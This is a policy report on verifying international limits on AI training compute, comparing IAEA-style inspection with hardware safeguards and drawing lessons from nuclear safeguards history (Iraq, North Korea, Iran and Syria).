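# Verifying limits on AI training compute: existing inspection agencies or purpose-built technical safeguards

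## What would be verified, and the two ways of doing it

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process that lets the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. States already have such processes for nuclear material, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. If they agreed to limit or declare their largest AI training runs, they would need one for computing too. Some proposals give the work to an inspectorate, an organisation whose staff have a legal right to check compliance on site. The usual candidate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or a body modelled on it. Other proposals rely on new devices in or around the computer chips that would produce evidence of what the hardware is doing.

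### Training runs and the hardware behind them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training determines their values. Computers run the model on a batch of data, measure the error in its output, adjust the numbers to shrink the error, and repeat. The whole process is called a training run. Afterwards, the developer can copy the finished model and use it for inference, which means running it to answer users.

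Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so its size is countable. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is FLOP, short for floating-point operations (floating point is the format in which computers hold numbers that are not whole). A rough estimate needs only four figures:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

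Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. A run using 20,000 of them at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days totals about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This scale is realistic, since training a leading model takes tens of thousands of processors running continuously for weeks or months, according to UN Geneva (2026). But 5,000 of the same chips would reach the same total in a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that an agreement can set its threshold as a total (FLOP) or as a speed (FLOP per second). An inspector can work out the speed by counting chips on one day, but working out the total requires knowing what the chips did for months.

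Limits are written in FLOP because training compute serves as a proxy for what a model can do, which is the actual concern. The most capable models tend to be trained with the most compute, which makes it a useful but imperfect proxy, according to the *Summary* of verification work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting advanced AI development. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that the amount of compute leading models need has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The proxy is imperfect because better algorithms get more ability from the same number of operations, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time.

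The stronger reason is that compute can be physically inspected. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas chips are expensive physical objects that draw power and give off heat. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings around them, and buyers spend tens of billions of dollars on them each quarter.

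Few firms can make advanced AI chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies hold over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It is less clear which chips an agreement should cover. Harack and colleagues warn that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as chips built for AI work, so an agreement must either include them or accept a gap.

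### A reference case, and the claims to check

Suppose two rival states sign an agreement that requires each to declare every training run above a set amount of compute. In arms control, the party showing that it complies is called the prover and the party checking is called the verifier. Here each state is both. Some real proposals are stricter. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of training itself, along with dangerous AI research. The checking problem is much the same in both cases, because a state that can hide an undeclared run can also hide a banned one.

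To be confident in the other side, each state needs answers about three things.

*Location.* A verifier needs to know where the chips are, because watching known sites won't reveal what happens at an unknown one. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres (warehouses of networked computers), since many data centres train no AI and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to secure.

Inspectors would need to verify whether chips are training a model or only running finished ones (inference), and most chips that can do one can do the other. OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI also estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one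 for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A developer that declared a fleet of that size as serving customers would have ample capacity for a large secret training run.

An *identity* check establishes whether a training run matches its declaration. A state could understate the compute, or declare one model and train another. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a claim that training is following an agreed set of code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

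Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a declaration's correctness, which is whether it is true, and its completeness, which is whether it includes everything it should. Identity is a matter of correctness, while location and use bear mostly on completeness, which is harder to establish because the prover has to show that something did not happen. The claims also require different evidence. An inspector can count chips by looking at them, but can learn very little that way about which model they are training.

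None of the three concerns the finished model's internal workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for examining those workings inadequate for giving another party reliable evidence.

### The agency and the devices

The IAEA, founded in 1957, supports civilian nuclear technology, writes safety and security standards for it, and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Its Department of Safeguards does the checking, using measures called "nuclear safeguards". *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the department compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and what other sources show, and reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. The agency has no mandate over computing. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" mostly mean a new institution modelled on it, though not all have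 the same one in mind. *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (Brundage) reduces the idea to access, meaning inspectors can get into the supply chain and the biggest data centres, and credibility, meaning nearly everyone accepts the inspectors as competent and neutral.

A technical safeguard is a device or protocol that produces evidence of how computing hardware is being used. On-chip safeguards are part of the AI chip. Off-chip safeguards are attached to the servers, cables or power supply around it, such as a network tap that records the data passing between servers or commits to a record of it. Some leading chips already have security features that a verifier could use. Harack and colleagues expect that new features designed into chips would take years to reach a useful share of the world's stock, whereas off-chip devices might need only months of concentrated work.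 The estimate of months looks optimistic, because they also list the cost and difficulty of deploying network devices at scale among the open questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagree about hardware verification between rival states, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

A small community of engineers is working on the off-chip route. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a workshop where about 40 people broadly agreed on a basic design. The prover declares its workloads, and the verifier checks them with a separate secure computer cluster and with devices that technicians can fit to an existing data centre. The system is meant to work without either side having to trust the other's chips.

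### Two questions in one

Choosing between an agency and technology involves two separate choices, who inspects and with what instruments. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them, and the technical mechanisms for checking compliance. Any institution could in principle use any mechanism, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Methods inspectors already use | Purpose-built devices |
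|---|---|---|
| **An existing agency** | The IAEA collects itemised lists of data-centre hardware, as it now does for nuclear material (a tool from Krawec) | IAEA inspectors install and read off-chip devices of the kind Cankaya describes |
| **New inspectors** | Inspectors under a new treaty count chips and set up cameras (an option from MIRI) | A neutral data centre checks records from new network devices (Harack and colleagues) |

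The top row is partly extrapolation. Krawec takes no position on whether there should be an IAEA for AI, and rates the hardware list as hardly feasible for now because no central body can demand it. Cankaya wants an inspector to be able to walk into a data centre in Shenzhen or Tennessee and prove what ran there, but does not settle who would employ the inspector.

"New inspectors" also covers two different arrangements. A treaty can create its own organisation (treaty-made inspection), or the parties can inspect each other directly (party-on-party inspection). MIRI's model for chip counting is START, a party-on-party treaty under which American and Russian officers visited each other's nuclear bases. Giving an existing body such as the IAEA a new task is delegated inspection.

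Separating the question of who inspects from the question of which instruments they use keeps an argument about one from being mistaken for an argument about the other. For example, the IAEA employs few chip specialists, but this is a staffing problem and not evidence against network taps. A skilled state might also tamper with a chip's security features, which would be a problem for every inspectorate that relies on them.

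The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers hardware-based verification most attractive where the parties cannot find an outsider they all trust to do the auditing. But this approach still requires people. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates human site visits as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to give continuous coverage. Recent work tends to combine the approaches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) has layers of verification on the chip, off the chip and through personnel. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American and Chinese researchers among others, treats oversight, technical proof and infrastructure as complementary.

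### Why the question is live

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI developers, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They say that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. According to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI responded that AI development may at some point accelerate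 so much that the world will need to pace it, and Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for tools for doing so.

A limit on training compute is one tool that would fit the letter's request, though the letter doesn't mention one. It also mentions no agency or device, and the phrase "technical and governance" leaves open the choice between inspectors and instruments.

As of 5 December 2026, no binding international limit on training compute exists. At a September summit that brought no major breakthroughs, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, President Trump announced that he and President Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*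 (2026)). The one specific understanding from their meeting was that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The newest American step, an accord on 3 December, set dates for six companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The accord is domestic and gives foreign governments no way to check anything.

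## How the IAEA checks declared nuclear material

The IAEA's safeguards start from what states report. Most safeguards agreements follow a model text that the agency published in the early 1970s as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153). A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude one of these agreements, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement because it covers all the nuclear material in the country. The agreement is meant to deter states from diverting a significant amount of material from peaceful use and to detect it promptly if they do, and inspectors do not have to prove that anyone meant to build a bomb.

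The two most important materials are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment plants raise that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and reprocessing plants separate it chemically from the used fuel.

### Declaring, inspecting and measuring

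A state first declares its nuclear facilities, their designs and the material in them. Each facility has one or more material balance areas, which are zones where the operator measures everything that enters or leaves. The operator keeps accounts for each area. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* covers reports including an inventory change report, a physical inventory listing and a material balance report. According to Krawec, the physical inventory listing gives the type, quantity, form and exact location of all the material, with any changes since the last report.

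Inspectors compare the building with the declared design, because an undeclared pipe or door could let material bypass the measuring points. They start before construction is finished. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), inspectors are already checking the design of J-MOX, a Japanese plutonium fuel plant whose main building should be finished in 2028. They are also checking the design of Finland's underground repository for spent fuel.

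Inspectors then check the material itself. At an ordinary power reactor it comes in numbered fuel assemblies, so much of the work is counting. Used assemblies sit in a pond, where their radiation makes the water glow faintly blue, and inspectors look for this glow to confirm that an assembly is real. The agency recently approved a partly autonomous robot that makes this check more accurate and reduces the time staff spend near the radiation.

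Powders, gases and solutions are harder to check because they have no serial numbers. Inspectors weigh the containers and measure their radiation with portable detectors. They also take small samples for chemical analysis, which is slower but more exact. The samples go to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria or to a network of 26 qualified laboratories, some in the United States, China and Russia. The IAEA runs regular comparison exercises to check that the laboratories get the same results. It also shares an on-site laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan. At enrichment plants, inspectors can use a system called COMPUCEA to analyse uranium samples without the delay of shipping them.

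### How much, and how soon

No inspectorate can measure everything all the time, so the IAEA defines how large a loss it must be able to detect, and how quickly. The size threshold, called the significant quantity, is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for processing losses. The timeliness goal is the longest the agency wants to take to detect that this much material is missing.

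| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The timeliness goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon part. It might need only weeks for separated plutonium, but it would first have to reprocess spent fuel or further enrich low-enriched uranium.

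A one-month goal is useful only if inspectors can get into the sites. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) says it reminded the government by letter on 30 July 2025 that the goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium was one month. At the time, access to the sites damaged in that summer's military attacks was still unsettled.

The significant quantity also determines how many items inspectors check. Article 6 of the IAEA's agreement with Iran, which follows the model text, lists random sampling among the methods the agency must use. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To steal 8 kg, someone would have to empty four cans. If inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four, the standard approximation is:

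cans to check ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/r))

Here N is the number of cans (200), β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft (0.1), and r is the number of cans the thief must empty (4). Inspectors therefore need to check 88 cans. If the agency only needed to detect losses of 80 kg, the thief would have to empty 40 cans and inspectors could check about 11.

The thief could instead take 40 grams from every can, which also adds up to 8 kg. Each can would then be only 2 per cent short, and a quick radiation reading might not show it. So inspectors combine quick tests on many items with exact measurements on a few.

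### The material balance

About once a year, the operator of a plant that handles loose material takes stock, and the agency closes the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

If a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, adds 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and measures 540 kg at the end, its material unaccounted for is 10 kg. That is more than a significant quantity, but the gap can arise without anyone taking plutonium. Some sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste, and every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, which can even make the figure negative.

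Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent would make the year's balance uncertain by about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and accounting alone cannot exclude a loss of that size. At a plant handling 100 kg a year, the same percentage would be only 1 kg.

Suppose the agency wants to detect 95 per cent of real losses and raise false alarms in only 5 per cent of years when nothing is missing. A loss then has to exceed about 3.3 standard deviations of the material balance. If one standard deviation is 80 kg, the smallest loss the agency could reliably detect is about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

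Closing the balance more often lowers the reliable detection limit. In one month the plant handles about 670 kg, and 1 per cent of that is just under 7 kg. Ignoring errors in measuring what is still inside the plant, the limit is then about 22 kg, which is a twelfth of the yearly figure but still nearly three significant quantities.

A thief could take a little material each month, and whether monthly balances would reveal the loss depends on the type of measurement error. Random errors partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 23 kg over the year. If a scale always reads 1 per cent high, the monthly errors add up to 80 kg.

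The IAEA routinely prepares a statistical evaluation for every plant that handles loose material and has more than one significant quantity in stock or passing through. It uses these evaluations as the basis for finding that nobody has diverted declared material at these plants. The arithmetic above shows why it also needs other evidence for the largest plants.

### Seals, cameras and frequent visits

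The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes accountancy as the agency's basic measure, with containment and surveillance as important complements. Containment means walls, casks and seals that material cannot pass without leaving a trace, and surveillance mostly means cameras. Together they preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. If an inspector measures a can, seals it, and finds the seal intact a year later, the original measurement still holds.

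In the eight-tonne plant, this means inspectors don't have to remeasure the sealed cans of finished plutonium at every stocktake. Cameras and radiation monitors cover the exits, which were identified in the earlier design check. These measures don't reduce the 1 per cent error in measuring the plant's flow, but a thief who used that error to hide 80 kg in the accounts would still have to get it out of the building undetected.

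The IAEA uses seals and other devices to check declared nuclear material. Inspectors can check its new passive seals on the spot instead of sending them back to headquarters, as they did with the older ones. A new model of electronic seal is already in use at eight facilities in four states. In some spent-fuel stores, a "laser curtain" detects anyone entering the area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately.

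A seal shows that nobody has opened a container, but not what is inside, so someone has to measure the contents before it is sealed. If a camera fails, inspectors may need to remeasure everything it was monitoring. The IAEA says its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended monitors are available more than 99.9 per cent of the time. That figure accounts for breakdowns but doesn't measure how well the devices resist tampering.

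Many of the devices work when no inspector is present, and some send their data to headquarters. In Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some facilities, this equipment has helped the agency keep track of the material.

Inspectors also visit often, within limits set by INFCIRC/153. For a plant handling plutonium, the yearly maximum for routine inspection is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. Small plants have a fixed minimum allowance. For 8,000 kg, the formula gives about 2,700 inspector-days, enough for seven inspectors on site every day. Because of the square root, a plant with four times the plutonium has only twice the allowance, so large plants depend more on instruments.

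### Comparing three streams of information

The IAEA evaluates the state as a whole as well as each plant's accounts. It combines the state's reports and its own findings with satellite images, trade records, news, scientific papers and information that governments volunteer about each other. According to Krawec, an internal database collects open-source items twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each one by hand.

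Krawec argues that the system works because the agency compares the streams of information. An operator who alters the accounts to hide a loss still has to explain why the accounts don't match the inspectors' measurements. The agency can also compare trade reports, because some states voluntarily report their exports of uranium concentrate. If an exporter reports shipping 100 tonnes and the buyer reports receiving 80, the agency can ask about the difference.

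The comparison is less reliable when the sources are not independent. To save money, the agency shares some equipment with national authorities, which have supplied cameras for joint use and written software for reviewing data. A state that could alter the readings from shared equipment could make them match its false report.

A group of specialists evaluates the evidence on each state and plans the inspections there. The group considers every route the state could take to obtain material for a bomb and estimates how long each would take. A route that would take two years or less counts as near-term. Routes that are short or involve sensitive material get the most attention. The IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states by mid-2025, and for almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

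For 2025, the IAEA reached a conclusion about the use of nuclear material in 179 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to elbalad.news' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic report on the agency's annual statement. For 75 states, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude this only for declared material, partly because many had not accepted the wider access of the Additional Protocol. It reached no conclusion for 11 states with few or no nuclear activities, whose older agreements suspend most reporting and inspection.

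The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntary agreements instead. For them, the IAEA's conclusion covers only the material under safeguards at selected facilities. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an agreement on AI training, are among the five, so they have never gone through the full cycle as inspected states.

### Staff, money and equipment

The operation is small for what it covers. Inspectors carried out more than 3,150 field verifications at over 1,380 sites in 2024, according to the IAEA's annual report, and nearly 3,000 at more than 1,400 sites in 2025, according to elbalad.news. In 2023 they spent over 14,000 days in the field, *Nuclear Engineering International* reported, which averages to about 38 inspectors in the field each day. The whole agency, including departments that don't work on safeguards, employs about 2,500 people, according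 to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

The IAEA also relies heavily on equipment. During 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Nuclear verification gets €171.4 million of this, or 39 per cent of the operating part. That is about €120,000 per site, which also covers the laboratories and the analysts in Vienna. Member states have frozen the budget in cash terms, although the agency safeguards a record amount of material.

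The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments came soon.

The IAEA employs inspectors and runs a large set of purpose-built instruments, which its agreements require it to use. Article 6 of the Iranian agreement calls for "instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points" as far as technology permits. People still have to install the devices, check them for tampering and follow up when something looks wrong.

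The IAEA's combination of checks took decades to build, and the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that nuclear inspections began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities.

The IAEA is still developing its monitoring technology. Software that uses deep learning to review surveillance images is now approved at seven Canadian facilities and has greatly reduced the time inspectors spend looking through footage. J-MOX will rely heavily on unattended instruments, which the agency is preparing while the plant is under construction. Adding devices to existing sites can be slower. At Canada's older reactors and their fuel stores, the IAEA had finished installing cameras at one site by mid-2025 and was still discussing with Canada what equipment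 for the other facilities would cost and who would pay for it.

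## Finding what was never declared

Accounts, seals and cameras help inspectors judge whether a declaration is correct, but they are much less useful for judging whether it is complete. In its statement for 2006, for example, the IAEA concluded that Iran's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, but said it had made no progress on the open questions about whether Iran had declared everything.

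### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and in the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the reactor fuel it had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the accounts in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment that it never reported, some of it at Tuwaitha. The agency evaluated one facility at a time and did not look for nuclear material elsewhere in a country. Many people also believed, wrongly, that it had no legal right to do so.

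Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms gave an IAEA "Action Team" far wider powers than ordinary inspectors have. A former inspector calls them "dream conditions for verification" in *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, an interview published by PNNL, a US government laboratory. The team still had to know where to go. According to the IAEA's own account, the press had speculated about secret work for years, but nobody had hard information. National governments held what little information existed and passed edited versions to the team.

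Following one of these leads, which came from overhead images, inspectors went to an army barracks to look for equipment from an enrichment site at Tarmiya, but Iraqi forces obstructed them. The agency's director general then travelled to Baghdad, and Iraq promised free access. On 7 July 1991, Iraq admitted to enrichment work in a new declaration.

Iraq disclosed more in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the general in charge of its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then described a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel by April 1991. Bombing had stopped the programme in January 1991. The IAEA judged that the extraction would have been a blatant violation that inspectors could readily have detected. The agency's accounting would probably have exposed the removal of declared material, but it had missed an enrichment programme that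 made little use of that material.

With enough access, inspectors eventually established most of what Iraq had done. By December 1998 no key nuclear disarmament issues remained, according to an IAEA summary in the Acronym Institute's archive, although missing documents left some doubt about Iraq's progress on weapon design and centrifuges. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no sign that Iraq had revived the programme. They were right, although American and British intelligence had wrongly concluded otherwise. Papers that governments gave the IAEA about an alleged uranium purchase in Niger turned out to be forgeries. Inspectors need outside leads, but they must also be able to test and reject them.

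North Korea is the main case in which inspectors' own measurements first suggested undeclared production. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples and used the americium in them to date the separation. Plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, that decays into americium at a known rate. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago it happened. The samples pointed to several separations over several years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared.

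Chemical analysis could not show where the rest was, so the agency used satellite images from a member state. These showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold reprocessing waste. Samples of the waste would have helped settle how much plutonium North Korea had separated. In February 1993 the agency's board called access to the sites "essential and urgent". North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found that the agency could not rule out diversion and referred the case to the Security Council.

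### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the board confirmed that existing agreements gave the agency the right and the duty to check that states' declarations were complete. The drafters of INFCIRC/153 had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material that states reported. A few states still dispute this reading. The older agreements also give the agency few ways to check. Routine inspectors may go only to agreed points in declared facilities. The agency can request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but the North Korean case showed that such a request can quickly lead to a confrontation.

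In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for an agreement that a state can add to its first one. A state that accepts it must also report on activities that involve little or no nuclear material, such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for tiny particles left by enrichment and reprocessing, which persist for years.

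The IAEA says it can draw a conclusion about the absence of undeclared material and activities, as well as about declared material, when a state has the protocol fully in force. It looks for signs of undeclared work in every state with a comprehensive agreement, but its policy is not to report finding none if the state has no protocol. Even with a protocol, the conclusion means only that inspectors looked properly and found nothing. Hans Blix, who led the agency during the Iraqi and North Korean cases, told the board that no system could give absolute assurance. He had also warned that inspectors cannot search an entire country without information about where to look.

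The search is much easier when the state cooperates. South Africa had secretly dismantled seven nuclear explosive devices by 1991 and disclosed them in 1993, according to SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute. South Africa gave inspectors wide access and its old production records, so they could compare the declared stock with years of operating history. Rival states that sign an agreement on AI training may not cooperate as fully.

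### Iran and Syria

Iran had declared its reactors and nuclear material, but it had not told the agency about a large enrichment plant it was building at Natanz. An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly revealed the site in August 2002. Inspectors visited it in February 2003. They later took samples at a workshop in Tehran and found particles of enriched uranium, although Iran had renovated the building before letting them in. In November 2003 the agency's board noted that Iran had enriched uranium and separated plutonium at undeclared facilities.

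In 2009 Western governments revealed another enrichment plant, at Fordow, that their intelligence services had been watching. Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to cooperate with the agency's investigation and ratify the Additional Protocol, but Iran ignored most of these demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Iran accepted much closer inspection under a 2015 nuclear deal, then withdrew much of the inspectors' access after the United States left the deal.

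Syria's only declared reactor was a small research reactor near Damascus. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert. In April 2008 the United States published intelligence that identified the building as a nearly finished reactor of a North Korean type. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, complained that neither government had shared its evidence before the attack.

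Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It allowed inspectors one visit, in June 2008, and their samples contained uranium particles that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria then refused further access. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor, and in June its board found Syria in breach of its agreement, almost four years after the bombing.

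In Iraq, Iran and Syria, someone outside the agency supplied the location, and inspectors collected physical evidence that other governments could accept. Inspectors without access to national intelligence would probably have missed the Syrian reactor. But an accusation from Israel or the United States would have carried less weight without independent samples to support it.

Inspectors can also lose track of material they once knew well, as Iran's recent history shows. Israel and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. The two sides signed a new inspection agreement in Cairo in September, but Massoud (2025) reported in *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* that Iran had still not put it into effect by late October. Iran later declared the agreement void after three European governments triggered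 the return of UN sanctions. By January 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that the attacks had spared but none of the three bombed sites, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in early 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the conflict. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said the memorandum explicitly put work on Iran's nuclear material under the agency's supervision, but Iran's foreign ministry said no visits to the bombed sites were planned (The Free Press Journal, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). In September Grossi said the agency had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors were back at Bushehr by October, but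 normal inspections had not resumed, according to dpa-AFX's *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In mid-November the agency was still urging Iran to readmit inspectors step by step.

The main worry is roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the 2025 strikes. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول*, an Arabic report on the agency's November findings. The agency has seen no sign of rebuilding at the bombed sites, but Grossi told the Security Council that satellite monitoring is no substitute for access on the ground.

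### Two ways to hide computing

Unlike nuclear work, computing leaves no radioactive dust, so a verifier would need other traces to find a hidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the search into checking that known data centres are not doing large amounts of unreported work and checking that no large unknown collection of chips exists. Such chips could be in an undeclared building or in an undeclared part of a known data centre. To find chips hidden in a known data centre, inspectors could borrow the IAEA's practice of comparing a building with its declared design.

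A state that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it. If verifiers have a 95 per cent chance of catching unreported work in known data centres but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30 per cent. Better instruments in the known data centres would not raise it. A state could also split a violation between known and unknown sites and stay just under the limit in each, so one proposal is to leave a margin below the agreed threshold.

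### Sales records, power and satellites

Verifiers could start with sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the treaty proposal from Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would have each government collect several years of records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers, and international inspectors would spot-check samples of them. Scher and colleagues expect these records to give some assurance even against secret state projects, because a classified programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

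Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to on the order of a million, which would still be enough for many large training runs. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of data centres, which was limited to the largest sites, covered only 15 per cent of the chips.

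Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which has to remove the heat that chips produce from nearly all the power they draw. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites use the same kinds of coolers as hospitals and offices. The figure rests on a single open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better.

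Whether that limit is good enough depends on the agreement's threshold. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and the most permissive would allow them up to 10^27. The table shows how long a site would take to reach each threshold if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Visible to satellites if not concealed | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
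|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other buildings | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign | 290 days | 790 years |

A site too small for satellites to recognise would need decades to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but could exceed a limit of 10^24 in a month. Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that verifiers could not then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A developer could also divide one training run among several sites.

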